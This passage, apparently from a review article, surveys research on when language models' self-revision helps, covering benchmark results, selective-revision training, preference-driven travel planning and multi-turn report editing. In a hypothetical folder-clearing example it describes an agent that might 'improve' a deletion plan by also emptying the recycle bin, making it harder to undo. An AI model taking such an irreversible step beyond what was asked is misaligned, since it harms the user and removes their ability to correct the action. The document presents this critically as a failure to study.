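To test the explanation, the researchers kept the reasoning the models had already written and forced them to end it with a valid letter or number. If the gains came from readability, this should shrink them towards the change among readable answers. Where unreadable answers were common, the gains moved a median of 71% of the way to that change. (The paper says this covers eight combinations, but only six in its table meet the stated cut-off, and the 71% is the median of those six.) Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. The remaining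 5.3 points may be real improvement, or the forced ending may have given the model another chance to answer.

Part of Zhang's GSM8K result could have the same cause. Qwen2.5-7B at first got only 21.7% of those easy problems right, yet *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports 76.0% for the same model on MATH-500, which is much harder. So many of the model's answers in Zhang's test were probably incomplete or unreadable. If that also happened to Llama-3.1-8B, its gain of 25.5 points overstates how much its reasoning improved.

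Making an answer readable is still useful, especially if another program has to act on it, but a higher token limit or a fixed output format may achieve this with less computation than revision. In one exploratory check with Qwen3.5-4B, the researchers added "Therefore, my final answer is" to GSM8K answers that the program couldn't read. The model completed 63.5% of them correctly, while the full revision procedure got 19.2% right.

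When answers were already readable, a gate for choosing which revisions to accept could help little. The 0.8B and 2B models often changed readable answers, usually for the worse, but their confidence was too poor a guide to which changes to accept. The larger models' confidence was often more useful, but they rarely changed a readable answer. Even perfect selection would have improved their scores by at most about 3.6 points over the better of always revising and never revising. Only Qwen3.5-9B on the trivia test TriviaQA seemed to have both a good enough confidence signal and room to improve. There, a gate fixed in advance gained 0.5 points on new questions and did not clearly beat a random gate.

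These findings are limited because the researchers did not register their plan publicly and chose the rule for excluding data after seeing early results. Their comparison of small and large models rests on only four versions of Qwen3.5. In five tests of two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, revision raised scores by 8 to 27.5 points but produced no net gain among readable answers. However, more than a quarter of the first answers were unreadable in four of these tests, and one test stopped early when the provider withdrew free access to Hy3.

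### Where a second look works better

Revising without new information helps on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on problems that differ in how easily a model can check its own answer. The easiest answers to check were true or false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but can be checked by substituting them into the formula. On these problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%, and revising spoiled no more than 2.1% of any model's answers.

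When Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its answers to a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, it changed 12.75% from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Across the benchmark's tasks, revision tended to help more where answers were easier to check or took more reasoning. It helped little or not at all where answers were hard to check and took little reasoning, such as recommending films. In the word game Codenames, where there is no single right clue, Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell. An agent that changes nearly everything it reviews probably isn't distinguishing good work from bad.

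The agent can sometimes make its work easier to check. It can run the tests on a program, compare a plan's total price with the budget, or list the files that a delete command would match. Each of these steps gives the agent evidence it didn't have when it wrote the first draft.

Outside feedback can help far more than self-review. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. When the models had to find their own mistakes over five rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 31.3%, gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the researchers told the models which requirements they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points, reaching 98.4%. The strong models could fix their mistakes once told about them but couldn't find them on their own. However, the feedback came from the same checklist used for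 scoring, so it was much more complete than what most users would say. Newer models have also replaced all of these.

Training can make a model better at deciding when to revise. Jiang and colleagues trained models to check each answer and rewrite it only if the check found an error. The rewards covered both the answer and the check, with a bonus for correcting a wrong answer and a penalty for changing a correct answer to a wrong one. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

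| Training | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 53.2% | 52.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| Always revise (SCoRe) | 61.9% | 63.9% |
| Revise only when a check finds an error | 62.2% | 65.2% |

Most of the improvement over the original model came from better first answers, and the selective method beat constant revision by only 1.3 points. Before training, revision slightly lowered the score, but after training it raised the score by 3 points. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to verify their solutions checked them much more accurately and used fewer tokens per problem. When stakes are high, a developer using Jiang and colleagues' method could increase the penalty for changing a correct answer to a wrong one, though their experiments covered only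 math problems with equal stakes.

### When the standard is what the user wants

When an agent revises a plan meant to satisfy a user's preference, it has to check the plan against its own guess about that preference, whereas a mathematics problem has the same answer whoever asks. The folder agent may notice that its command points at the wrong directory. But if it has wrongly concluded that the user wants deletion, its check won't catch that mistake. It might even try to improve the plan by also clearing the copies in the recycle bin, which would make the deletion harder to undo.

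The repair rate for such a misreading is close to zero unless the agent finds evidence it had overlooked. When the repair rate is zero, the positive term in the formula is also zero, so even a good gate can only limit the damage.

Checking a plan against the best guess of what the user wants can also make a justifiably cautious plan worse. Suppose the folder agent has chosen to archive the folder rather than delete it because there is no backup. A reviewer that checks whether the plan matches what the user most likely wants will change it to deletion, which lowers the expected utility from 0.55 to −9.1. The reviewer should instead compare the expected utilities of the two plans.

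*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested revision when users have preferences they haven't stated. For example, a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would accept a lower rating if the meals were much cheaper. People often don't think of such trade-offs until they see the options. For each of 88 trips, an agent could revise the list of requirements, using up to ten answers or reactions from a simulated traveller. A separate planner then chose a trip that met the revised list.

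| How Gemini 3.6 Flash revised the requirements | Share of acceptable plans let in | Share of plans let in that were acceptable | Final plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 0.8% | 12.5% | 12% |
| Checked plans itself, without the traveller | 22.9% | 6.9% | 19% |
| Asked about preferences | 9.6% | 14.7% | 22% |
| Tested a possible trade-off with pairs of plans | 28.6% | 14.6% | 26% |
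| Showed plans outside the request | 43.6% | 14.2% | 35% |
| Given one correct trade-off | 53.8% | 26.5% | 55% |

The two middle columns give more weight to plans that the traveller would clearly like or dislike. Revising alone was better than not revising, but about 93% of the plans it let in were unacceptable by this measure. The agent had relaxed the requirements without knowing which ones the traveller would give up. Asking did better by only about three trips out of 88. Showing plans outside the request worked best, because the simulated traveller could judge a concrete plan even when the request had left out the trade-off.

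This advantage has limits. When the researchers let the same model revise freely in three ordinary agent systems, simulated travellers accepted 31% to 36% of its plans, about as many as when it only showed plans outside the request. The researchers also built an acceptable trade-off outside the request into every trip, which favours methods that search there. The simulated travellers' preferences never changed, whereas real people may change theirs as they see options. But the simulated choices seemed fairly realistic. When 20 people judged 12 of them, a majority agreed with 11 and the vote on the other was tied.

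How much revision helps personalised writing also depends on what the reviewer knows about the user. *PREFINE* (2025) revises stories with a simulated critic. The stories improved steadily over several rounds when the critic had a list of criteria for that user, and little when it didn't. When the drafts were already personalised, more revision helped on one dataset but not on another. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) similarly bases its critic on the user's profile. The critic in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (2025) also gets a description of what the user needed from the answer. That is new information about the goal, which an agent in real use often has to get by asking.

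### Revising after the user responds

A user's feedback can correct a misreading, but the agent still has to change the right part of the plan and leave the rest alone. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five agents that search the web and write long reports. After each report, a simulated user asked for missing content or a different format, or simply told the agent to reflect and revise.

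The agents made about 90% or more of the requested changes in nearly every case. But they also lost or weakened an average of 31% of the points they had already covered when the user asked for content, and 21% when the user asked only for a new format. Asking for one missing point therefore left most of the agents' reports less complete. When told only to reflect, the agents lost or weakened fewer points, about 13%, but only one of the five clearly gained coverage. Perplexity's agent, Sonar Deep Research, left out all its citations in 68% of the reports it revised after that instruction.

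Later revisions also undid earlier ones. Sonar's reports met 90% of all the requests so far in the second version, but only 66% by the fourth. One likely cause is that an agent may start again instead of editing the existing report. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) notes that LangChain's Open Deep Research, one of the five agents, repeats the whole process and rewrites the report from scratch each time.

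Having a separate model make the revisions helped. For OpenAI's agent, it cut the share of damaged points from 29.6% to 10.7%, and coverage rose by 5.1 points instead of falling. But the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 30.4 points with the editor and 22.2 without it. The agents also did less damage when they received several requests at once, so it may be better to collect a user's comments before revising. The feedback was clearer than much of what real users write, and most of the underlying models were small or old.

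*Trip+* (2026) found similar problems in travel planning, where agents could meet basic constraints but struggled to revise an itinerary over several turns and fit it to the traveller. Checking only whether an agent made the requested change correctly would miss much of the damage to the rest of the plan. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that tests report both what a revision added and how much of the sound original content it kept.

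A user's edit to one part of a plan is also evidence about the rest. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, describes edits as a reliable signal for updating an agent's view of what the user wants. Suppose the folder agent is 90% confident that the user wants ten folders deleted, all with backups, and proposes to delete them. The user changes one to "archive". If the same preference applies to all ten, this edit lowers the agent's confidence in deletion to about 55%, as in the earlier example with β = 2. Archiving is now the better action, so the agent should not carry out the rest of the plan unchanged. If the user is still there, the agent should ask one question covering the other nine folders rather than silently change them, because the question is worth about 2.5, against a penalty of 0.3 for asking.
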